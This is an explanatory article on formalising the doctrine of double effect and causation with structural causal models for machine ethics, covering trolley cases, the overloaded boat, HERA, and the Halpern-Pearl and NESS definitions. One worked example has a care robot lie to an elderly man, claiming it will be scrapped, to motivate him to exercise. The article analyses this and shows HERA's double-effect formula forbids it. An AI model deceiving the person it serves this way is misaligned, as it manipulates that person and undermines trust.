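# Causal models of intention and moral permissibility in machine ethics

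## Double effect and causal models: the background

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with programs that can judge actions by moral rules. Many of these rules depend on what an action causes and on whether the agent intends a harm or only foresees it. Since about 2015, several research groups have tried to define causation and intention precisely enough for a computer to check them. Much of this work uses structural causal models, which describe a situation as variables joined by equations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl is largely responsible for their present form. A common test case is the principle of double effect, a rule from Catholic moral theology about when a person may do something that will also cause harm.

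### Two trolley cases

In the ordinary trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track, next to a man heavy enough to stop the trolley. The only way to save the five is to push him into its path.

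In both versions of the trolley problem, one person dies if the bystander acts and five die if not. Yet most people approve of pulling a lever to divert the trolley and reject pushing someone into its path, as Edmonds (2025) reports in *Thought experiment 10*. Jacobin's obituary *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020), written by a philosophy teacher, reports that no more than two or three students in any of the teacher's classes have objected to diverting the trolley. It adds that nobody would think there was a problem if this were the only case.

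The British philosopher Philippa Foot invented the first version of the trolley problem in 1967, with the driver of a runaway tram in place of the bystander. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, added the footbridge in 1976 and gave the problem its name. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) described another variant, the loop. The side track rejoins the main line ahead of the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the body of the man on the side track did not stop it. The bystander still only pulls a lever, but now the plan works because the trolley hits someone. People tend to judge this less permissible than the ordinary case, which suggests that the physical act of pushing does not fully explain why they object to the footbridge case.

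### The principle of double effect

One explanation is that the deaths play different roles in the plan. On the ordinary side track, the man's death contributes nothing, since the five would be just as safe if he jumped clear at the last moment. On the footbridge, the plan fails unless he is in the way. The principle of double effect is based on this difference. It holds that harm may be permissible as a proportionate side effect of a good aim, but not as an end or a means.

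The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan set out the modern wording in 1949, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*. An agent may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
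4. There is a reason grave enough to justify allowing the bad effect.

Pulling the lever meets every condition. The act is neutral in itself, the bystander wants to save the five and has no wish to kill the one, the one's death does nothing to save them, and saving five lives is a weighty reason. The push also saves five and kills one, so it meets the proportion condition. But it fails the means condition, and it fails the intention condition too if choosing a means counts as intending it.

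The means condition is still useful in formal work, even though that overlap makes it look redundant. A program can use the causal structure alone to work out whether the bad effect produces the good one, with no information about anyone's state of mind.

The wording of the means condition also affects which acts it permits. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, requires the good effect to follow from the action at least as immediately as the bad one, in the order of causality though not necessarily of time. Taken literally, this means counting steps along a causal chain, and it would forbid an act whose harm is two steps away and whose benefit is five steps away on a separate branch. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s own gloss, that the bad effect must not produce the good one, brings the condition back to Mangan's.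 A programmer has to choose between these two readings, although human readers easily overlook the difference.

People who cite the principle loosely often forget the proportion condition. A doctor who foresees a death is never excused merely because the doctor did not intend it. Otherwise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a doctor could treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. In 1977 the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that agents who cause harm as a side effect must also accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. A milder, secular version of the principle does not absolutely ban harmful means, but holds that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect may not be good enough to justify the same harm as a means.

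Ordinary moral judgement seems to roughly follow the doctrine of double effect. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) cites a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which many participants worked through a series of dilemmas. Their choices fitted the doctrine regardless of their background or the order of the cases. This is evidence about how people judge, but it doesn't settle whether they judge correctly.

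### From Aquinas to Foot

Discussions of double effect usually start with *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas observed that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended and the other "beside the intention". A man who defends himself may save his life and kill his attacker. The act takes its moral character from what he intends, so it is lawful if he intends to save his life and uses no more force than he needs.

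Scholars dispute whether this already amounts to the modern principle because they disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". The Jesuit scholar Vicente Alonso argued in 1937 that for Aquinas a person intends only the final goal. On that reading, the defender may deliberately kill as a means of staying alive, which the modern principle forbids. Mangan replied that Aquinas elsewhere counts intermediate goals as intended too, and that he calls it wrong to intend a killing in order to defend oneself. Mangan's reading seems more natural, though he grants that the text is not entirely clear. Anyone who formally defines intention must also decide whether it covers means.

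Cardinal Cajetan, commenting on Aquinas in the early sixteenth century, held that people intend their means as well as their ends. In his example, a physician intends a patient's health and the medicine or diet that will restore it, but not the weakness that the medicine also causes. For about another century, theologians applied the idea case by case, to matters such as war and helping with other people's wrongdoing. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, one of the Salamanca theologians whose joint work is known as the *Salmanticenses*, treated it in terms general enough for all of moral theology. He also made the proportion condition a matter of degree, requiring a stronger reason when the evil is greater, more certain, or harder to prevent once its cause is at work.

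The principle reached present-day secular philosophy largely through Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In Foot's formulation, a person intends, in the strict sense, the ends of an action and the means to those ends. Foot borrowed Jeremy Bentham's phrase "oblique intention" for consequences that the person foresees but that are neither ends nor means. The doctrine is that one may sometimes bring about by oblique intention what one may not directly intend.

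Foot compared the tram driver with a judge who faces a mob holding five hostages. The mob will kill them unless the judge finds a culprit for some crime, and he can save them only by framing and executing an innocent man. In both cases, saving five people means that one dies. If the man on the narrow track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not go on to kill him, but if the judge's victim proved hard to hang, the judge would have to see that he died some other way. Foot did not think this contrast vindicated the doctrine of double effect, and ended up explaining the cases by arguing that the duty to avoid injuring people is stricter than the duty to help them. Still, asking what would happen to the plan if the victim escaped has turned out to be very useful, because the answer can be calculated from a causal model.

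### End, means, side effect and accident

Four terms need defining before we turn to the models. An end is what the agent acts for, which in both trolley cases is the survival of the five. A means is an outcome through which the action brings about that end, such as the collision below the footbridge. A foreseen side effect is an outcome that the agent expects but does not aim to bring about, such as the death on the ordinary side track. An accident is a harm that the agent did not expect. If the bystander diverted the trolley onto a side track that looked empty, and it killed a workman sleeping there out of sight, his death would be an accident.

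Aquinas discussed killing by chance immediately after self-defence. He held that such a killing is not in itself a sin, because it is neither intended nor voluntary, but that a person who was doing something unlawful or took too little care is still guilty. Aquinas placed both the attacker's death and the chance killing outside the agent's intention, so intention alone cannot distinguish a side effect from an accident. They differ in what the agent expected. A model therefore cannot distinguish them unless it represents the agent's beliefs, however detailed its account of causes.

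### A two-equation model

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that fixes its value from the values of others. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, gives a very small one for the ordinary trolley case. The variable A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. O₁ is 1 if the five die, and O₂ is 1 if the man on the side track dies. There are two equations for the outcomes:

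O₁ = 1 − A

O₂ = A

The model computes the left side of each equation from the right side, so changing the value for a death does not change the value for the lever. The action A gets its value from a background variable, which stands for whatever led the agent to choose as they did. Background, or exogenous, variables are the ones the model does not explain, while variables with equations of their own are endogenous. A context is a particular setting of all the background variables.

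Causal models also leave many background conditions implicit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, whose equations link the knob, the igniter and the flame but omit the oxygen in the air, which is assumed to be present. The trolley equations likewise omit the assumptions that the brakes have failed and that nobody can get off the track.

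Halpern's model is acyclic, meaning that one can order the variables so that each depends only on earlier ones. As a result, no variable affects itself, even indirectly, and each context has exactly one solution. If the context sets A to 1, then O₁ is 0 and O₂ is 1, which means the five live and the man dies.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x regardless of X's own equation. Computing do(O₂ = 0) means replacing the equation O₂ = A with O₂ = 0, keeping every other equation, and solving again. In the story, this intervention corresponds to the man leaping clear. It can change only variables that depend on O₂, so the man's survival does not imply that the agent didn't pull the lever.

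The model of the footbridge case differs in only one equation. A now stands for pushing the man off the bridge, and O₂ for his death. O₂ = A as before, but the fate of the five now depends on whether he dies, so O₁ = 1 − O₂. The two models compare as follows.

| Setting | Ordinary case | Footbridge case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | The five die | The five die |
| The agent acts | The five live | The five live |
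| The agent acts, with do(O₂ = 0) | The five live | The five die |

The two models agree on who lives and who dies for each action, so even a long record of actions and deaths could not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires an intervention on O₂. If the agent acts and an intervention spares the one man, the five live in the first model and die in the second. This is Foot's question about the victim who escapes. The footbridge equation is crude because it makes the five's survival depend on the man's death, when it is his body that stops the trolley. A modeller who gives the collision and the death separate variables may get a different verdict.

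A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened, in the same context, had something been different. For example, in the context where the agent pulled the lever, the man would have lived had the agent not pulled it. Halpern writes this as [A ← 0](O₂ = 0), with the intervention in square brackets and the claimed result in parentheses. The formula is either true or false in a given model and context, and a program can determine which by replacing the equation for A with A = 0 and solving the rest.

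### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented medical example in which questions at the three levels have different answers. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug for the disease saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug for high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have in this population.

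Seeing means using one observation to learn about another. Suppose an inquiry examines the doctors' record for grounds for suspicion and finds that 74 per cent of the treated patients survived, against 32 per cent of the untreated, which makes the drug look excellent.

Doing concerns the effect of an intervention. Suppose a health official is considering whether it is permissible to order everyone to take the drug. Under that order, 25 per cent of the population would survive, compared with 40 per cent under an order that nobody take it, so ordering the drug would lead to more deaths. The treated group had done well because most of its members were already resistant.

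Imagining concerns counterfactuals about cases that have already happened, such as whether a patient died because the doctor withheld a drug. Given that the patient went untreated and died, one asks what would have happened if the doctor had given it. Only about 2 per cent of patients who died untreated would have lived with the drug. A relative who had seen only the survival figures would blame the doctor, almost certainly wrongly.

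When the context is known, as in the trolley model, questions about doing and imagining require the same calculation, but the calculations differ under uncertainty because what actually happened is then evidence about the context. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that, for almost all models, data from one level are not enough to answer every question at the higher levels.

The do-calculus is easily confused with the causal modeling described here because the notation do(X = x) appears throughout the literature. It is a set of three rules for turning questions about interventions into questions that can be answered from observed data. Researchers need it when they have the causal graph and some data but not the equations. In most work on moral permissibility, someone has written down every equation, so the program computes interventions and counterfactuals directly from them.

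That is a convenient but large assumption. Bareinboim and colleagues call obtaining a fully specified model "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings, particularly where people are involved. When a program computes a moral verdict from hand-written equations, the verdict's reliability depends on the accuracy of those equations.

### From a model to a verdict

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes a software library that follows a simple procedure for checking actions against moral principles. (HERA stands for hybrid ethical reasoning agents.) A modeller first writes the situation down as variables and equations, along with the available actions and a number for how good or bad each outcome is. The next steps are to compute which outcomes the action causes and to identify which outcomes the agent intends. In HERA the modeller lists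 the intended outcomes, while other researchers try to derive them from the agent's preferences. The modeller writes the moral principle as a logical formula about causes, intentions and values, and the program checks whether that formula is true in the model. Because the principle is separate from the description of the situation, one can apply several principles to the same case and see where their verdicts differ.

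Double effect can also be formalized without causal models. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord express it in a logic with built-in operators for belief, obligation and intention, and use a theorem prover to check its conditions. The advantage of causal models is that the means condition can be derived from the equations, as in the table above. But choosing the variables is difficult, and the approach becomes harder to apply when an agent carries out a plan of several steps, when effects are uncertain, or when the agent is a trained AI system whose intentions nobody has written down.

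Judging an act by a check of this kind does not settle how to judge the person who did it. Foot illustrated this with merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous, and gravediggers who passed on the same oil because they needed the business. The gravediggers intended the deaths, while the merchants only foresaw them. Neither act was permissible, since making a living does not justify killing people in either case. Foot noted that a defender of double effect need not consider the merchants any less wicked than the gravediggers.

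Blame depends on the agent's beliefs and the cost of acting otherwise, both of which a test of permissibility can leave out. On Halpern's account, an agent deserves blame for an outcome only if the agent thought beforehand that the action might affect it, assuming that the agent's beliefs were reasonable. Someone who flips an unmarked switch, with no reason to suspect that it moves the points on a railway, may kill the man on the side track and deserve no blame. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but few people would blame him. Halpern therefore defines a degree of blameworthiness, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the agent's choice raised the probability of the outcome, reduced by the cost of the alternative. The modeller must judge how large that reduction should be. HERA's formulas only classify each action as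 permissible or forbidden, and they contain no term for what the agent knew.

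## Describing a moral situation as a causal model

Before a program can check whether an action is permissible, someone has to write the situation down as options, consequences, equations and values. The ordinary trolley case needs only two equations, but writing them still involves a moral choice about how to treat doing nothing.

### The causal agency model

Lindner and colleagues call HERA's format a causal agency model. It is a structural causal model in which every variable is either true or false, with extra parts that describe the agent. Its six parts are shown here for the trolley case.

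| Part | Contents | Trolley case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | a₁: throw the switch; a₂: refrain |
| C | Consequences | c₁: the one dies; c₂: the five die |
| F | An equation for each consequence | c₁ := a₁; c₂ := ¬a₁ |
| I | What the agent intends by each action | For a₁: {a₁, ¬c₂} |
| u | Whole numbers for how good or bad things are | c₁: −1; ¬c₁: +1; c₂: −5; ¬c₂: +5 |
| W | Options, each making exactly one action true | a₁ alone; a₂ alone |

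The sign ¬ means "not", and := means that the left side gets its value from the right. These are Halpern's two trolley equations with the numbering of the deaths reversed. An option sets the action variables directly, and the equations determine the consequences.

The value of an option is the sum of the values of the facts that hold in it. Throwing the switch comes to −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining to 1 − 5 = −4. Scoring both a death and its absence is redundant for ranking the two options, but it matters for HERA's version of double effect, which requires the agent to intend something with a positive value. Apart from the act itself, the bystander intends only that the five not die. If the modeller scored survival as 0, the bystander would intend nothing with a positive value, and the act would fail the principle.

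### Doing nothing

The equation c₂ := ¬a₁ determines whether the five die. The modeller could have written c₂ := a₂ instead, and every option would have had the same outcome, because the agent always takes exactly one of the two actions. The two equations give different results only under intervention. Suppose the agent refrains, so a₂ is true and a₁ is false, and we compute do(a₂ = 0) while leaving a₁ false. The five still die under c₂ := ¬a₁, so refraining made no difference to them, but they live under c₂ := a₂, so refraining caused their deaths.

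Lindner and colleagues deliberately choose ¬a₁. In their models, refraining may let harm happen but never directly causes it. Someone who thinks that letting die is as bad as killing would object that this choice decides the question before the program applies any moral principle. Halpern's model instead represents the two options as values of a single variable A, so the five deaths depend on A = 0 in the same way that the one death depends on A = 1.

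A separate variable for refraining is useful when there are more than two options. Suppose the bystander could also derail the trolley harmlessly, and call this a₃. Then ¬a₁ no longer means that the bystander does nothing, since it is also true when the bystander derails the trolley. The equation for the five has to become c₂ := ¬a₁ ∧ ¬a₃, where ∧ means "and".

People's judgements about omissions are mixed. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people tend to name actions rather than omissions as causes. But in one of its test stories, Janet, whose job is to oil a factory's machines, forgets to oil one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and does nothing, and the machine breaks down. The reference answer is that Kate's not oiling the machine caused the breakdown, although oiling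 was not her responsibility.

Other formats treat omissions differently. Berreby and Bourgne use a logic of events rather than structural equations. They distinguish actions and omissions from automatic events, and outcomes that an agent produces from those it avoids. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, assigns each scenario a default outcome, so if a model refuses to answer the footbridge case, its score reflects the five deaths. That seems reasonable for a system that others rely on to decide, since refusing to answer also has foreseeable results.

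The list of options matters as much as the treatment of refraining. In the version with a₃, derailing the trolley is worth 1 + 5 = 6, so a utilitarian check no longer permits throwing the switch. Halpern shows that the list also affects intention, using the example of someone who obeys an order with a gun to their head. If the modeller lists obedience as the only possible action, the person did not intend to obey, because Halpern's definition requires at least two possible actions. If the modeller also lists refusing and being shot, the obedience was intentional. Neither format has a rule for which alternatives to include.

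### The overloaded boat

In the second HERA case, a boat carrying too much weight is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, the other three passengers will survive. The actions are a₁, throwing the person overboard, and a₂, refraining. With ∨ for "or", the equations are:

c₁ := ¬a₁ (the boat sinks)

c₂ := a₁ ∨ c₁ (the biggest person dies)

c₃ := c₁ (the other three die)

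The deaths have values of −1 and −3, and survival has values of +1 and +3. The crew intends {a₁, ¬c₃}. Throwing the person overboard has a total value of −1 + 3 = 2, and refraining has a total value of −1 − 3 = −4.

The model needs a variable for the sinking, even though the sinking has no value of its own, because it is the common cause of the deaths. The trolley model, with one death if the crew acts and three if it does not, doesn't fit this case because the biggest person dies either way. A modeller could get the deaths right without the sinking by writing c₂ := a₁ ∨ ¬a₁, which is always true, but then no intervention on another variable could save the biggest person, even one that kept the boat afloat. Writing c₂ := a₁ ∨ c₃ also gets the deaths right, but it makes the biggest person's drowning depend on the deaths of the other three, so in the model a helicopter that picked up only those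 three would save all four. With the sinking included, the program can use do(c₁ = 0) to compute that all four survive if the crew refrains and the boat stays afloat anyway. Whether throwing the person overboard counts as causing their death is a harder question, which depends on the definition of causation.

In both the boat and trolley cases, the agent sacrifices one person to save several. Compared with refraining, throwing the switch leaves one man worse off, while throwing the biggest person overboard leaves nobody worse off. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert and colleagues (2017) used causal agency models to sort dilemmas by this difference and predicted that people would find cases like the trolley harder. Lindner and colleagues report that the study supported this prediction, though the results are labelled preliminary in the paper's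 full title.

### The lying care robot

The third case is a chain. A robot has the task of getting the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat well, but he is very unmotivated. So the robot tells him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails. He believes it and starts exercising. With a₁ for telling the lie, the equations are:

c₁ := a₁ (Mr Smith has a false belief)

c₂ := c₁ (he is motivated)

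c₃ := c₂ (he exercises)

c₄ := c₃ (he is healthy)

Health is worth +5 and its absence −5, while motivation and exercise have no value of their own. The robot intends only the lie and health, {a₁, c₄}.

The badness of lying still needs a value, and Lindner and colleagues offer two ways to assign it. A consequentialist, who thinks that acts are wrong only because of their results, gives −1 to the false belief. A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong in themselves, gives −1 to the lie. When the lie works, the total is 4 either way. If Mr Smith sees through it, which we can model with do(c₁ = 0), only the deontologist's penalty remains.

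Whether the modeller assigns the negative value to the act or to a consequence also affects how much the size of that value matters. Under HERA's formula for double effect, any negative value on the act itself forbids the act, so −1 has the same effect as −1,000. A negative value on a consequence can be outweighed if the consequence is only a side effect. If the modeller assigns the negative value to the false belief, the formula still forbids the lie, but it does so because the false belief is a means to Mr Smith's health.

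### Beliefs and preferences

A causal agency model has one set of equations, and the outcome of each option is certain. Halpern instead starts from what the agent believes and wants, represented by an epistemic state (Pr, K, u). K is the set of causal settings that the agent considers possible, where a causal setting is a model together with a context. Pr gives the probability of each setting before the agent acts. u gives a utility to each world, which is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables.

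For example, suppose the bystander is 90 per cent sure that the lever is connected to the points. Let the background variable L be 1 if it is connected and 0 if not. The equations become O₁ = 1 − A × L for the five deaths and O₂ = A × L for the one death. K contains a setting with L = 1, which has probability 0.9, and another with L = 0, which has probability 0.1. Pulling the lever then has a 90 per cent chance of saving the five and killing the one.

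The probabilities in the model need not be the agent's actual beliefs. Someone who has had several beers may sincerely think that driving home is safe. A doctor may prescribe a drug without having read the warning about patients with heart conditions. Halpern would judge the doctor by the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warning, and the definition lets the modeller use whichever distribution seems appropriate. I think this is a strength of the format, but it means someone has to decide what the agent ought to have known.

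The two formats also use u for different things. In Halpern's, it represents what the agent prefers, and in HERA it represents what is morally good or bad. In one of Halpern's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill a cousin so that he can get an inheritance. Louis assigns 100 to the cousin's death and −200 to going to jail. A HERA modeller would give the death a negative value and record separately that Louis intends it. Halpern needs the preferences because his definition derives intentions from them. But if a modeller used Louis's preferences in a moral check, the program would count the cousin's death as a good consequence.

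HERA also attaches values to single facts and adds them up, whereas Halpern assigns a value to each whole world. Valuing single facts takes much less work, since ten yes-or-no consequences need at most 20 numbers but can combine into 1,024 worlds. Applying the means condition also requires knowing which fact is bad, and the value of a whole world does not show that. Halpern faces a related difficulty in defining the cost of an action, and has to compare worlds that differ only in the variables that make the action costly.

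Adding values can give the wrong total because they can interact. Suppose a child losing either parent is worth −4, but losing both is worth −20. Adding gives only −8 for losing both. The modeller can correct this with another variable, true when both parents die and worth −12, but every causal check must then include that variable too. In practice, most of Halpern's examples also add values. The world in which Louis kills his cousin and goes to jail, for instance, is worth 100 − 200 = −100.

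Values can also change with circumstances. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, describe a smart home in which having the lights off always has a value of +1, while poor visibility has a value of −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night. Their system switches to a different set of values when a logical condition, such as "it is night", becomes true.

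### Intentions supplied by hand

Lindner and colleagues let a HERA modeller enter any set of intentions that meets three conditions: the intentions must not contradict each other, they must include the action itself, and the action must causally influence every intended consequence. Under the third condition, for example, the bystander cannot intend to stop the rain by throwing the switch.

An example in *A Formalization of Kant’s Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) shows how much depends on this entry. Kant's rule is that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. To express it, Bentzen and Lindner add background conditions, the people affected, and a record of whether each action or consequence affects someone for better or worse. The original causal agency model did not represent people, which Lindner and colleagues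 had listed as a limitation. In the example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. If Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness, the formalized rule forbids the gift because he is using Alice merely as a means. If the modeller adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the rule permits the gift, even though the flowers, the equations and everyone's feelings stay the same.

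Dennis and colleagues found that users had trouble specifying the goals of each action, because this requires a good understanding of the causal network. Their system instead asks for a general list of goals, and counts a consequence as an action's goal if it is on the list and the action causes it. This is easier for the user, but it also counts a welcome by-product as a goal when the action was done for some other reason.

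### Models from text

Lindner and colleagues described having to build models by hand as a limitation, and hoped that robots would eventually learn them from observation or conversation. Language models can now do parts of this work. The prompts in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) instruct a model to describe the consequences of each available action in at most two sentences of ordinary prose. In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model drafts ethical rules for a particular planning problem and a person refines them, partly because the correct interpretation of a principle such as beneficence depends so much on context.

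*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) goes further towards a formal model. It uses a language model to pick out the dilemmas in a text and encode the facts and competing duties as true-or-false statements. A program called a solver then checks whether the statements can all be true together, which can reveal that two duties conflict. But unlike structural equations, these statements have no direction from cause to effect, so they do not determine what would change under an intervention.

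Zhang and colleagues come closer to extracting a causal model. They use a language model to list the events in a short story, their order, and whether each occurred. The models they tested identified over 90 per cent of the events correctly. However, the method doesn't produce equations. Zhang and colleagues ask the language model directly whether each event was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, and whether it was intended or broke a norm, then apply a fixed procedure to the answers. The final causal judgements were right only about 65 to 72 per cent of the time. Four people averaged about 66 per cent on a sample of 100 stories, so some of the errors probably reflect stories on which people disagree. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models alone are not enough to identify causes and that the method needs a more formal symbolic component.

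Reconstructing a causal model from a longer text is harder. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 292 academic papers that each contain one main causal diagram, which the models must reconstruct from the text. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average F₁ score of 0.535, where 1 means recovering the whole diagram and adding nothing wrong. Supplying the names of all the variables raised its score only to 0.551, so finding the variables was not the main obstacle.

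The errors are informative even though none of these papers was about a moral dilemma, their diagrams had 25 variables on average, and stronger language models have come out since. The models almost never reversed the direction of a cause, and the text gave some support to 85 to 90 per cent of the links they proposed, but only 17 to 33 per cent of the links matched the published diagram. So most of the proposed links were plausible ones that the human modellers had not chosen to draw. A better language model may not remove that difference, because a text can support several reasonable diagrams.

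## Deciding which outcomes the action causes

On the overloaded boat, the biggest person would have drowned anyway, so whether the crew causes that death depends on the definition of causation. A rule such as "never cause a death" has no definite meaning until the programmer chooses a definition.

### The but-for test

Under the law's standard but-for test, an act causes an outcome if both happen and the outcome would not have happened without the act. In a structural causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both hold in the actual context and setting X to some other value would make the outcome false. The test works well in the ordinary trolley case, where pulling the lever causes the death of the man on the side track because he would otherwise have lived.

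The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In an example Halpern uses, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands by with a rock he would have thrown if Suzy hadn't. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are BT = 1 − ST and BS = ST ∨ BT. Computing do(ST = 0) makes BT equal to 1, so the bottle shatters anyway and Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause. This is a case of preemption, in which one process produces an outcome before a second can. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) discusses a version in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor waits to fire if the trainee loses nerve. On the but-for test, the trainee's shot did not cause the death.

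Overdetermination, in which two events occur and each is sufficient for the outcome, causes a similar problem. If two snipers' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment, neither shot is a but-for cause of the death, because the other would have killed the victim anyway. If a program used this test to enforce a rule against killing, accomplices could evade the rule by making sure that no single person's action was necessary for the death.

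### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced it with a simpler version. It keeps the but-for test, but allows us to hold some other facts as they actually were while we run it. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

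1. **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
2. **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that the outcome is false after the intervention [X ← x′, W ← w].
3. **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The definition needs AC3 because X can stand for several variables at once. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

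When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. A single event that is a but-for cause is therefore also a Halpern-Pearl cause. Replacing the but-for test with this definition can add causes but never remove them, so a rule against causing harm can only become stricter.

If Billy is waiting as a backup and does not throw, we can put BT in W and hold it at 0. Setting ST to 0 then leaves the bottle whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

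A harder version has both of them throw, with Suzy's rock arriving first. The equation BS = ST ∨ BT treats the two throws alike, so the model needs variables for whose rock hits. Halpern adds SH for Suzy's and BH for Billy's:

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

In the actual context, Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH = 1) and Billy's does not (BH = 0). Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have hit. But if we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set Suzy's throw (ST) to 0, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw (BT) is not a cause, because setting it to 0 leaves SH at 1, and the bottle shatters whatever else we hold fixed.

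The earlier versions also allowed W to take values it did not actually have, which led to odd results. In a case from Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. The 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version blocked this result with a more complicated condition. The 2015 version does not need that condition because it only lets us hold W at its actual values, and B did not actually fire while C did.

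AC3 matters most in cases of overdetermination. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to start a forest fire. Removing only one would not prevent the fire, but removing both would, so the cause is the lightning and the match together. Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause" and says that parts often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. The snipers' shots are also parts of a cause. A programmer has to count parts, because testing only single variables as causes would give the result that neither sniper killed anyone.

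### The boat, worked both ways

Suppose the crew throws the biggest person overboard. The model's equations are c₁ := ¬a₁ for the sinking and c₂ := a₁ ∨ c₁ for this person's death.

| Setting | The boat | The biggest person |
|---|---|---|
| The crew throws the person overboard | Stays afloat | Dies |
| The crew does not | Sinks | Dies |
| The crew does not, with do(c₁ = 0) | Stays afloat | Lives |

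The but-for test compares the first two rows. The person dies in both, so under this test the throw does not cause the death. The Halpern-Pearl definition also lets us use the third row, which holds fixed the fact that the boat did not sink. The person lives in that row, so under this definition the throw causes the death.

A rule that forbids any action that causes any harm permits the throw under the but-for test, since the throw doesn't cause the one death and the other three passengers live. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the same rule forbids the throw. The rule permits refraining under both definitions, because HERA's equations never make refraining a cause of harm. A program that applied this rule with the Halpern-Pearl definition would therefore permit the crew only to let all four people drown.

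That verdict is unattractive, but it does not show that the but-for test gets the causation right. If the crew had thrown someone overboard for fun a minute before a freak wave sank the boat and drowned everyone aboard, few people would deny that the crew had killed that passenger. The boat equations are also the same as those for Suzy and the waiting Billy, with the throw overboard in place of Suzy's throw, the sinking in place of Billy's, and the death in place of the broken bottle. Anyone who accepts the Halpern-Pearl argument about the bottle has to accept it about the boat too, or explain the difference.

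The third row may differ because it describes an overloaded boat that stays afloat for no reason. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) proposed combining the theory of causation with a theory of what normally happens. In later work on this approach, a scenario less normal than the actual one cannot be used to establish a cause. Halpern applies normality to a case where a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim survives only because of the antidote, so under the definition without normality, the bodyguard saved the victim's life, even though the bodyguard's action led to the poisoning.

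The same restriction might stop the throw overboard from counting as a cause, but it might also stop Suzy's throw from counting, since in that story Billy always throws when Suzy does not. Someone has to rank the scenarios by how normal they are, and that ranking can determine the moral verdict.

### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The main rival approach comes from the legal scholar Richard Wright, who proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. Beckers turns this into a definition for causal models. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome holds whatever values the other variables take. A fact is a direct NESS cause if it belongs to a sufficient set of actual facts that would not be sufficient without it. A fact is a NESS cause if it leads to the outcome through a chain of direct NESS causes.

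The trainee's shot is sufficient by itself for the victim's death, so it is a cause regardless of what the supervisor would have done. Each of the two snipers' shots is also a cause on its own, rather than part of a joint cause.

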